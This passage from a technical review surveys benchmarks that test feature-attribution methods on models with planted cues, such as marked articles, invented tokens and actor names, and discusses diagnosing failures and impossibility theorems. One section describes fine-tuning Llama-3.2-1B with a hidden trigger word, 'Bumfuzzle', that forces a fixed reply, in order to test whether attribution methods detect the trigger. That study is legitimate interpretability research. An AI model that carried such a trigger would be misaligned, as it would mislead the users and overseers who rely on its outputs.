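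Experimenters usually start from a pretrained model, which already associates words with each other. In *GECOBench* (2024), a text benchmark with known ground truth, BERT's existing gender biases affected the attributions, and retraining some of its layers improved the attributions.

### Articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues ran their early experiments on 12,000 beer reviews and avoided pretrained models. They assigned labels at random, as they had for the bird photographs. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label.

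In their network, a bidirectional LSTM produces a vector for each word in the review. An attention layer then averages these vectors with weights that add up to 1, and people often interpret the weights as attributions. Zhou and colleagues expected almost all the weight to fall on articles. The network was over 97% accurate, but articles received 8.6% of the weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Their average share of the weight over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

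In two more datasets, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review. In the other half, they were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random.

| Informative articles | Weight on them | Their share of words | Weight on uninformative articles | Their share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 15.9 ± 25.7% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Second half | 12.0 ± 8.4% | 3.8% | 12.6% | 4.1% |

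One network trained on the first dataset put its attention exclusively on the informative articles, but the pattern didn't persist in other runs.

A likely reason for the poor results is that the weights apply to the LSTM's vectors, which mix information from neighbouring words. For example, the vector for "beer" can encode the article in front of it. Replacing the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately would test this explanation.

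Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which a selector picks some words and a classifier sees only those. When all the articles were informative, two such models picked articles almost perfectly when they had to select between 7% and 15% of the words, except that one model, at the lowest rate, tended to pick the first few words of the review. When only half the articles were informative, the models still picked almost only articles, but the one trained by reinforcement learning often missed informative articles and picked uninformative ones. This doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the selection includes an informative article, but it misleads a reader about which words mattered.

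### Invented tokens in BERT

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested methods that explain an existing network, unlike attention and rationales, which are parts of the network itself. They planted invented tokens in film reviews and Wikipedia comments, in three patterns. In the simplest, one token decides the label. In another, a token counts only if a second one is present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides the label.

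BERT was at least 99.7% accurate on test texts with planted tokens. A BERT model trained without the planted tokens scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. The results were similar when the planted token contradicted the original label.

The table shows how often BERT's highest-scoring token was the planted one, for the simplest pattern. SST2 contains short sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains reviews about ten times as long.

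| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the slope vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean of the slopes | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
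| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two gradient rows differ only in how they combine the same slopes. For slopes of $(3,-3,1,-1)$, the mean is 0 but the length is about 4.5. Anyone who tested only the mean would have wrongly concluded that BERT's gradients contain little information about the cue.

With the zero baseline, integrated gradients matched input times gradient to two decimals for every dataset and pattern, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. This may be because BERT rescales embeddings to a standard size before its first layer. Shrinking an embedding to a tenth of its length would then barely change the output, and nearly all of the change would happen too close to zero for the sum over steps to capture.

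The ranking was different for an LSTM, where input times gradient found the single planted token every time, while the length of the gradient found it in only 37% of the Wikipedia comments. Input times gradient fell to 0.35 on IMDB when the label also depended on a second token. Bastings and colleagues trained one network per condition, so some of these differences may be specific to the networks they trained.

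### A trigger word in Llama

Lee and colleagues extended the approach to a text-generating model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". To preserve its other behaviour, they also trained it on the same prompts without that word, paired with the original model's replies.

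The researchers made two versions of the model and trained the second more aggressively to respond to the trigger. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the trigger's tokens. Feature ablation is occlusion applied to tokens, and here it replaces them with white space.

| Method | First version | More aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 ± 0.102 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
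| Shapley sampling | 0.057 ± 0.063 | 0.669 ± 0.066 |
| LIME | 0.018 ± 0.056 | 0.367 ± 0.113 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 ± 0.077 | 0.135 ± 0.168 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 ± 0.138 | 0.040 ± 0.239 |

We can read the two versions as an ablation of how firmly the model learned the rule. Every score rose even though the methods and their settings stayed the same, and the ranking of the methods didn't change. From the first version alone, Lee and colleagues might have concluded that all five methods fail on language models.

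The ablation isn't clean, though. Both versions appear to have obeyed the trigger in every test, so checking the replies wouldn't have distinguished them. But the first solved about half of a set of school mathematics problems, like the original model, and the second solved 8%.

Feature ablation measures changes in the reply's probability, which other words can still affect, so the score of 0.078 may be correct. In the second version, no token other than the trigger had a noticeable positive effect in 1,000 prompts. The character's probability was likely so close to 1 that only removing the trigger could lower it.

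Feature ablation also has a built-in advantage, because it removes the word that defines the rule. Its perfect score mainly confirms that the second version follows the rule.

Shapley sampling gave a third of its positive attribution to other tokens. Some of these tokens must have affected the output when white space replaced much of the prompt, which made the prompt unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. Too few samples can't explain the result, because a token that never affects the output gets zero in every sampled order.

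Lee and colleagues attribute the weak results of LIME and KernelSHAP to nonlinearity, as they did for tabular data. But a rule that depends on one word is linear in whether that word is present. It becomes nonlinear if the software splits "Bumfuzzle" into several tokens that must all be present. Switching the whole word on and off as one feature would test this. Too few samples could also be a cause, as was likely for KernelSHAP on tabular data.

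They suggest that the straight path used by integrated gradients is unsuitable because no states exist between two tokens. That is plausible, but the white-space baseline, too few steps or a probability near 1 could cause the same failure, so an experimenter should vary each separately.

### Varying the strength of a cue

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) varied the model's reliance on a planted cue more gradually. They inserted actors' names in film reviews, one name for each label, and trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the reviews. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained names, inserting the name associated with the opposite label lowered accuracy from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones. At 1%, the model misclassified every review with the opposing name.

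They also weakened the cue by letting each name sometimes appear with the wrong label. When a name matched its label only 80% of the time and appeared in 0.1% of reviews, the opposing name still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

These drops measure reliance without using an attribution method. An experimenter could score attribution methods at each level and check whether attribution to the name rises with the size of the drop, a trend that a comparison of two versions of Llama can't show.

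### One decisive example in a prompt

A cue can also be part of the prompt. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, gave models prompts in which most examples fit two rules. "aa → aaaa" could mean "add two letters" or "double the letters". One decisive example, "vvv → vvvvv", fits only the first rule, so the answer for "i" should be "iii". They expected the decisive example to get the highest attribution.

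They fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on five tasks of this kind and a simpler lookup task, and analysed only correct answers. Erasing one example at a time worked best, though they acknowledge that the design favours this method. The size of the gradient usually came next, and integrated gradients did worst of the gradient-based methods on all six tasks. In a test on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, zeros were a better baseline than padding.

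Gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model which example was most informative worked better on larger models, but became less accurate as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100. Gradient-based methods held steady or improved over that range.

Even erasure often failed to identify the decisive example. Ye and colleagues investigated why by removing that example and checking which rule the small Gemma model then followed.

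| Task | Correct without it, if rule A applies | Correct without it, if rule B applies | Erasure ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position (A) or odd letter out (B) | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Add (A) or multiply (B) | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb tense (A) or first article (B) | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Adjective (A) or title case (B) | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

In the tense task, the model follows rule A by default. Rule A is correct for half the questions, so the model can answer those without the decisive example. If erasure picked one of the ten examples at random on those questions and always found the decisive example on the rest, it would be right 55% of the time, which is close to its results on the two tasks with a strong default.

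Ye and colleagues treat these misses as a limitation of attribution methods. But if attribution is defined by changes in the output, an example that changes nothing should get no credit, so the ground truth is partly at fault. Excluding questions that the model answers just as confidently without the decisive example would make the test fairer. The title-case task needs another explanation, because erasure did badly there even though the default is much weaker.

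### Scores that reward keeping more words

Without a planted cue, researchers usually use perturbation scores instead. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in two scores that treat attributions as probabilities. If token $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps its embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. The expected number of tokens kept is therefore $\sum_i s_i$, so a method with generally higher scores keeps more of the text. The comprehensiveness test removes tokens with the same probabilities, so a method with higher scores removes more of the text.

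The differences were large on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's representation to zero. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Expected words kept | Sufficiency score, higher is better |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
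| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random numbers beat every established method. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ tokens equals a fixed value $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Suppose one method gives four words scores of $(0.9,0.5,0.3,0.3)$ and another gives their squares. The first keeps 2 words on average and the second keeps 1.24, although both rank the words in the same order. At $\pi=0.5$, the correction uses $\alpha=1$ for the first and $\alpha=0.5$ for the second, which makes their scores equal. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and compare the areas under the curves.

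After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on each of the three models tested. The comprehensiveness score remains doubtful, because on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model random scores averaged 0.377, above DeepLIFT (0.370) and integrated gradients (0.366). Either these methods are no better than chance on that model, or the score reflects something other than correct attribution. Huang and Chan acknowledge that texts with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural ones.

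Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. However, Huang and Chan chose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model using the same two scores, which gives it an advantage over methods with default settings.

### Model sizes and tasks covered so far

The 70-billion-parameter model had no planted cue, so its correct attributions are unknown. Other recent work on language models also lacks planted cues. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the highest-scoring tokens with white space and measures the loss of accuracy and confidence, while *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) replaces them with zeros.

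*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test by joining two passages, with the evidence for the answer in the second. GPT-4o and GPT-5 mark the tokens needed to answer the question, and these marks serve as the ground truth. The marks identify evidence in the text, but the tested model might rely on different words or on facts it learned in training.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) has stronger controls. It teaches Qwen3.5-4B invented facts with tokens that never occurred in pretraining, varies how it plants them, and trains three models per configuration. However, it tests methods that trace an answer to training documents, not to words in the prompt.

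The evidence on token attribution therefore covers models of up to about 1 billion parameters for cues planted by training, and up to 27 billion for rules planted in prompts. The largest of these models date from 2024. In most of the tests, the model outputs a label, a single character or a short string, so the results provide little evidence about attribution for long answers, extended conversations or agents that use tools.

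## Inferring the cause of a failure, and whether it carries over to real models

Many of the experiments described so far produced a bad score and a guess at its cause. Lee and colleagues, for example, could only suggest why integrated gradients missed the trigger word in Llama. Such a score is useful only if someone finds the fault that caused it and judges whether the same fault affects the models people use.

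### What one failing network refutes

Zhang and colleagues put the claim they test into logical form. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, $A$ an attribution method, $D$ a dataset, $M$ a score for the method's maps and $\gamma$ a pass mark. The method is faithful across the class if

$$\forall f\in\mathcal F:\quad M\big(A(f,D),\,f,\,D\big)\ge\gamma$$

One network that scores below $\gamma$ is enough to refute this claim, but one that scores above $\gamma$ doesn't prove it, because the other networks in the class remain untested.

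The refutation holds only if the failing network belongs to the class. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their network ordinary convolutional layers and a realistic size. That is enough if the class is all convolutional networks, whatever their weights. But users mostly need a method that works on the networks that training produces, and these may not include a detector that responds to one shade out of 16.7 million.

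Whether a method fails also depends on the pass mark, since LIME with Quickshift segments passed at 0.5 and failed at 0.6. $A$ has to include the method's settings, because the failure with a black baseline refutes integrated gradients only with that baseline.

One failure is enough to refute the claim that a method works on every model in a large class, whether the method fails on one network in a million or on half of them. To estimate how often it fails, an experimenter could draw networks at random from a narrower class, for example by training the same architecture from different starting weights. If the method passes on every one of 59 such networks, the experimenter can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 5% of the networks in that class, because $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$. This calculation doesn't apply to handcrafted networks, because they aren't drawn at random.

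### Telling five causes apart

A bad score can come from the method, its settings, its code, a model that learned something unexpected, or the definition of the ground truth. Lee and colleagues borrow the term "blame problem" for the difficulty of telling whether the method or the model is at fault, and write that handcrafted networks avoid it. Such networks rule out unexpected learning, but not the other causes. For example, the very large DeepLIFT error in their benchmark occurred on a handcrafted network, and they traced it to the code.

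Each cause calls for a different comparison:

| Suspected cause | What to change | What points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Only the ground truth | The grade changes although the scores don't |
| Code | The program, with the same formula and settings | Two programs disagree, or one disagrees with a calculation by hand |
| Settings | One setting, over a wide range | The error depends on the setting |
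| Model | The trained network, for a handcrafted one that follows the rule | The error disappears |
| Method | Nothing: calculate the formula exactly on a known function | The exact result is wrong at every reasonable setting |

The definition is the easiest to check because it needs no new attributions. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights can mean different things in different data. For example, the microphone model $x_1-x_2$ has scores of $(3,-2)$ at the input $(3,2)$. If $x_2$ records only the hum, the −2 is an error under the statistical-association definition. If instead $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and the target is their difference, $x_2$ is associated with the target, and the −2 is acceptable under the definition. The network, the method and the scores are the same in both cases, so the definition must be responsible for the change in the verdict.

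The last row of the table matters because ruling out other causes of a failure is weak evidence against a method. The experimenter may have overlooked one. An exact calculation is stronger evidence. For the three-feature function, the formula for input times gradient gives $(2,0,0)$, so rerunning the experiment would not change the result.

### Running each test on the true function first

In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) runs every synthetic experiment twice to separate the explanation method's errors from the model's. The first run uses the formula that generated the data as the model, so any error comes from the explanation method. The second uses a random forest, XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) and a neural network, each fitted to 3,000 noisy examples of the same formula.

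The study measures interactions between pairs of features. Let $v(x)$ be the model's output, and $v(x_{-i})$ the output after replacing feature $i$ with its value from another example. The interaction of features $i$ and $j$ is the average over many such examples of

$$v(x)-v(x_{-i})-v(x_{-j})+v(x_{-ij})$$

This is exactly zero for every replacement if the model has no term that combines the two features. The table compares Oh's method, CBFI, with k-SII, an established measure based on Shapley values. "Pairs found" is the share of the top-ranked pairs that actually interact. The table gives false interactions in standard deviations of the output, measured on a formula that contains no interactions.

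| Model | Pairs found, CBFI | Pairs found, k-SII | Largest false interaction, CBFI | Largest false interaction, k-SII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 | 0.069 | 0.042 |
| XGBoost | 0.911 | 0.943 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

Both methods work almost perfectly on the true function, so the problem arises when they are applied to the fitted models. A model without interactions would score exactly zero in the last two columns, so the nonzero scores there show that the fitted models contain interactions that the original formula lacks. The "false" interactions that the methods report are therefore partly real, but a benchmark that takes its ground truth from the formula counts them as errors.

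Oh notes that errors on fitted models combine the faults of the explanation method with those of the model. A third run could separate them by keeping the fitted model but calculating the ground truth from that model's outputs, with far more replacements than the method uses. Any remaining error would come from the method.

Oh attributes CBFI's lower precision on fitted models mainly to sampling noise, since it used only 200 replacements. The same number did no harm on the true function, where wrong pairs score exactly zero and even a noisy estimate for a true pair ranks above them. A fitted model is imperfect and gives wrong pairs scores slightly above zero, so noise can lift one of them past a weak true pair.

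The study also labels how each feature acts, for example whether the other features amplify it or make it redundant. When Oh chose each label by a vote across replacements, the labels for fitted models matched those for the true function in only 42% to 52% of cases. Averaging the effects first, and ignoring any below a tenth of a standard deviation, raised the match to 95%. But the voting rule apparently used a lower threshold, a hundredth of a standard deviation, and averaging with that threshold gave a match of 60% to 70%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from raising the threshold.

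### Two faults that hide each other

An experimenter who changes one factor at a time can miss a cause that depends on another factor. The function $x_1+\min(1,x_2+x_3)$ gives an example. Suppose an analyst runs integrated gradients at $(2,1,3)$ with two faults. The baseline is $(0,1,0)$, where $x_2+x_3$ already reaches the cap of 1, and the program evaluates the slope only at the input instead of along the path.

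| Baseline | Faulty program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0.25, 0.75) |

The analyst starts in the upper left, with neither the baseline nor the program corrected. Correcting either one alone changes nothing, but correcting both gives the last two features their full credit of 1. An analyst who tries only one correction at a time would naturally but wrongly conclude that neither matters and that integrated gradients can't detect those features.

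Oh's formula for pairs of features also works for pairs of faults. The last two features get a credit of 1 when both faults are corrected and 0 otherwise, so the interaction between the faults is $1-0-0+0=1$, which accounts for the whole effect.

Adding one fault at a time to the correct version is misleading in another way. Either fault alone removes the full credit of 1, so the two seem to cause a total loss of 2 when only 1 could be lost. Removing one feature at a time double-counts in the same way when the model multiplies two features.

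The completeness check gives a confusing clue here. With both faults present, the scores add up to 2 and the output rises by 2 from the bad baseline, so the check passes. After the analyst corrects the baseline, the scores still add up to 2 but the output rises by 3, so the check fails even though one of the faults is gone. Someone who trusted the check too much might bring the bad baseline back.

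Testing every combination of factors is safe, but five factors with two values each require 32 runs. Changing each factor once from the version with all the suspected faults and once from the version with none takes only 12, including the runs of those two versions. If a factor has a different effect in the two versions, it must interact with at least one other factor. The failure with a black baseline in AttributionLab is an interaction of this kind, because it occurs only when the baseline is black and the network reacts to black.

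### Failures as misplaced questions

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey instead trace many failures to unstated choices. They say each failure occurs when a method is "asked a question it was not designed to answer". A gradient, for instance, describes the effect of small changes near the input, so it is the wrong tool for measuring a feature's total contribution. They likewise regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, provided the researcher states the baseline and doesn't present the result as the only correct one.

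The black baseline in AttributionLab fits this view well. The credit a background pixel received was correct as a comparison with black and wrong only as a comparison with an empty background. But a rule to state the baseline wouldn't have helped someone who wanted to know which pixels the network counted, because they would still need to know which baseline matches that question.

DeepLIFT's error on the softmax network doesn't fit Sarpong and Commey's summary, because the question was suitable but the software calculated the answer wrongly. Similarly, KernelSHAP with too few samples gives a poor estimate of the answer to a suitable question. Sarpong and Commey do ask researchers to report sample sizes, but their summary is broader than the rest of the survey supports.

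Some of the remedies they propose also depend on the cause. For slopes that vanish along the path, they recommend more integration steps or DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. Neither helps with the heart-attack unit $\max(0,\,0.9x_1-x_2)$, where both methods give zero attributions at $(1,1)$ regardless of the number of steps.

### From synthetic tests to real models

Kim and colleagues conclude that results on SMERF, their benchmark of letters and boxes, can serve roughly as "an optimistic upper bound" on performance in more complicated real settings. Their evidence is that every method did worse when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background. This supports the claim for cluttered backgrounds, but the bound would hold in general only if every difference between a synthetic task and a real one made attribution harder.

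The conflict test in XAI-Units is a counterexample to this principle, since gradient methods did better on the trained networks than on the handcrafted ones. Lee and colleagues published results for seven methods on eight tabular tests, and in 10 of the 56 combinations the method scored better on the trained networks. Methods usually do worse after training, as Lee and colleagues expected, but not reliably enough to treat the handcrafted result as an upper limit on the trained one. These results don't directly contradict Kim and colleagues, who tested only trained networks. The trained networks in XAI-Units also still used synthetic data.

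AttributionLab is linked to real models only by a visual comparison with maps for a few photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. A count would be more convincing. For example, Zhang and colleagues could test whether the pattern is common in trained networks by measuring how often DeepSHAP gives opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour, over a thousand photographs and several networks.

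Even a result from real photographs may apply to only one kind of network. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to vision transformers. However, only one of the eight networks was convolutional, and the other seven were transformer variants. The study also had no ground-truth attributions, so its rankings depend on the scores it used. Class activation maps did well at placing attribution inside a box drawn around the object, but when Nishankar and colleagues used exact outlines instead, they found that much of this advantage came from the score itself.

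#### A shared mechanism

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built synthetic tests for concept bottleneck models, which detect named concepts in an input and then predict the label from them. They expect a finding to transfer when the real task shares the mechanism that produced the finding, which is a better criterion than realism.

In one of their tasks, a model checks images of completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. If each detector is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error on a board is

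$$1-(1-\epsilon)^{27}$$

The calculated chance of at least one wrong concept is 24% when each detector has an error rate of 1%, and 56% when the rate is 3%. The experiment showed a similar rise. Lower image resolution made each detector only a few percentage points less accurate, but it increased the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from a quarter to more than half. The standard model could then handle 59% of the boards by itself at the required accuracy, down from 80%. Skirzyński and colleagues expect the same loss in document checking, where many conditions must also hold at once. They don't expect the percentages to carry over, and warn that their absolute figures may be too optimistic.

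Another of their experiments shows how to identify the cause of a failure. When they trained a model with automatically labelled concepts and then replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, accuracy usually fell. The true values might have clashed with the flawed training labels, or the model might have relied on extra information in its predicted probabilities, which any correction would erase. To test this, they rounded the model's own predictions to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though none of the model's answers changed, which suggests that losing the extra information caused the original drop. They saw the same drop on two real datasets.

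The criterion also explains a case where transfer failed. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to distinguish images with one cross from images with two. Each training image also had a small box in one of the bottom corners, and the box's position revealed the class. The test images swapped the corners, so a network that had learned the shortcut got every image wrong. Several training methods that discourage attention to the box fixed this. Across these networks, those with more attribution on the crosses tended to do better on the test images.

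On medical images, the training methods again improved results on new data, but Viviano and colleagues found no strong link between those results and how well the attribution matched the regions experts had marked. They suggest that the cause of poor performance may not be in any particular part of the image. Unlike a misleading box, a difference between two hospitals' scanners could affect every pixel. The link was also imperfect on the synthetic images, where networks trained with the area around the crosses scrambled did well on the test images even though their attribution maps still highlighted the box.

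An experimenter can partly test whether a synthetic failure carries over to a trained network by checking whether that network has the mechanism that caused the failure. The failure with a black baseline requires a network that reacts to black, so one can compare the trained network's outputs for black, grey and blurred images. The numerical errors of integrated gradients on AttributionLab require the network's output to change only within a tiny part of the path from baseline to input, so one can plot the output's slope along that path for real photographs. If the trained network lacks the mechanism, the synthetic failure is no reason to distrust the method on that network.

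### What the impossibility theorems add

Experiments cover only the networks, settings and methods that someone has tried. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a result about every method that has two properties, completeness and what they call linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution is the same as if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

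The theorem concerns what a user can infer about the model near the input, such as whether slightly increasing one feature would raise the output. For example, consider a model with a single feature, where the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1)-f(0)$. All four models below have $f(1)=1$.

| Behaviour near the input | Output at the baseline | Attribution |
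|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 1 |
| Flat | 1 | 0 |
| Rising | 0 | 1 |
| Rising | 1 | 0 |

Attributions of 0 and 1 are each compatible with both kinds of behaviour, so knowing the attribution doesn't help a user decide between "flat" and "rising". Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, the class contains a model that has both.

They state the consequence as a limit on any rule that decides between two behaviours from the attribution alone. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. For every such rule,

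$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip reaches 0.5 on both, which already meets this limit.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must give some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour near the input with two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The result covers every baseline that meets the first assumption, so no such baseline makes a complete and linear method reliable for this purpose on all networks.

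The plain gradient is not complete, and the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient answers the question correctly if the neighbourhood is small enough. In the ablations on synthetic data, the gradient often did badly and integrated gradients did better, but those experiments mostly tested whether a method could identify the features that produced the output. The ranking reverses when the question is about small changes, which is good evidence for Sarpong and Commey's view of failure.

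Like the faithfulness test, the theorem is about the worst case. It guarantees that misleading networks exist but doesn't determine how often training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average over simple models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They derive that the attribution and the slope at $x=1$ have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of the models. For example, suppose $a=1$, $n=2$, and the baseline values average 0 while their squares average 0.75. The output at $x=1$ is 0 and the average output over the baseline is 0.75, so the attribution is −0.75, but the slope is +1.

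The published condition for this result restricts only the average of $X^n$ over the baseline, which isn't enough to guarantee the stated range. If the baseline is the single value 0.9 and $n=2$, the condition holds, but the signs differ in only about 1% of the models. The range is correct when the baseline values average zero.

For each of eight standard datasets, they also trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time across a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. Because the datasets are real, this result doesn't depend on whether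 findings from synthetic environments carry over to real models.

Later papers have described the theorem too loosely. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. The theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear, and two such methods could agree perfectly while both fail to reveal the local behaviour. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes it as a result about very complex models and contrasts it with its own proof that attribution can fail on extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. But Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples need only a few linear pieces, and their average result uses polynomials in one variable.

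The experiment on trained networks had ground truth without a synthetic environment, because the question was precise enough to answer by running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend rerunning the model instead of inferring the answer from an attribution. This works when a rejected loan applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would help. It is harder when the question involves many features at once, since the number of combinations grows quickly, or when the changed inputs are unlike anything in the training data.
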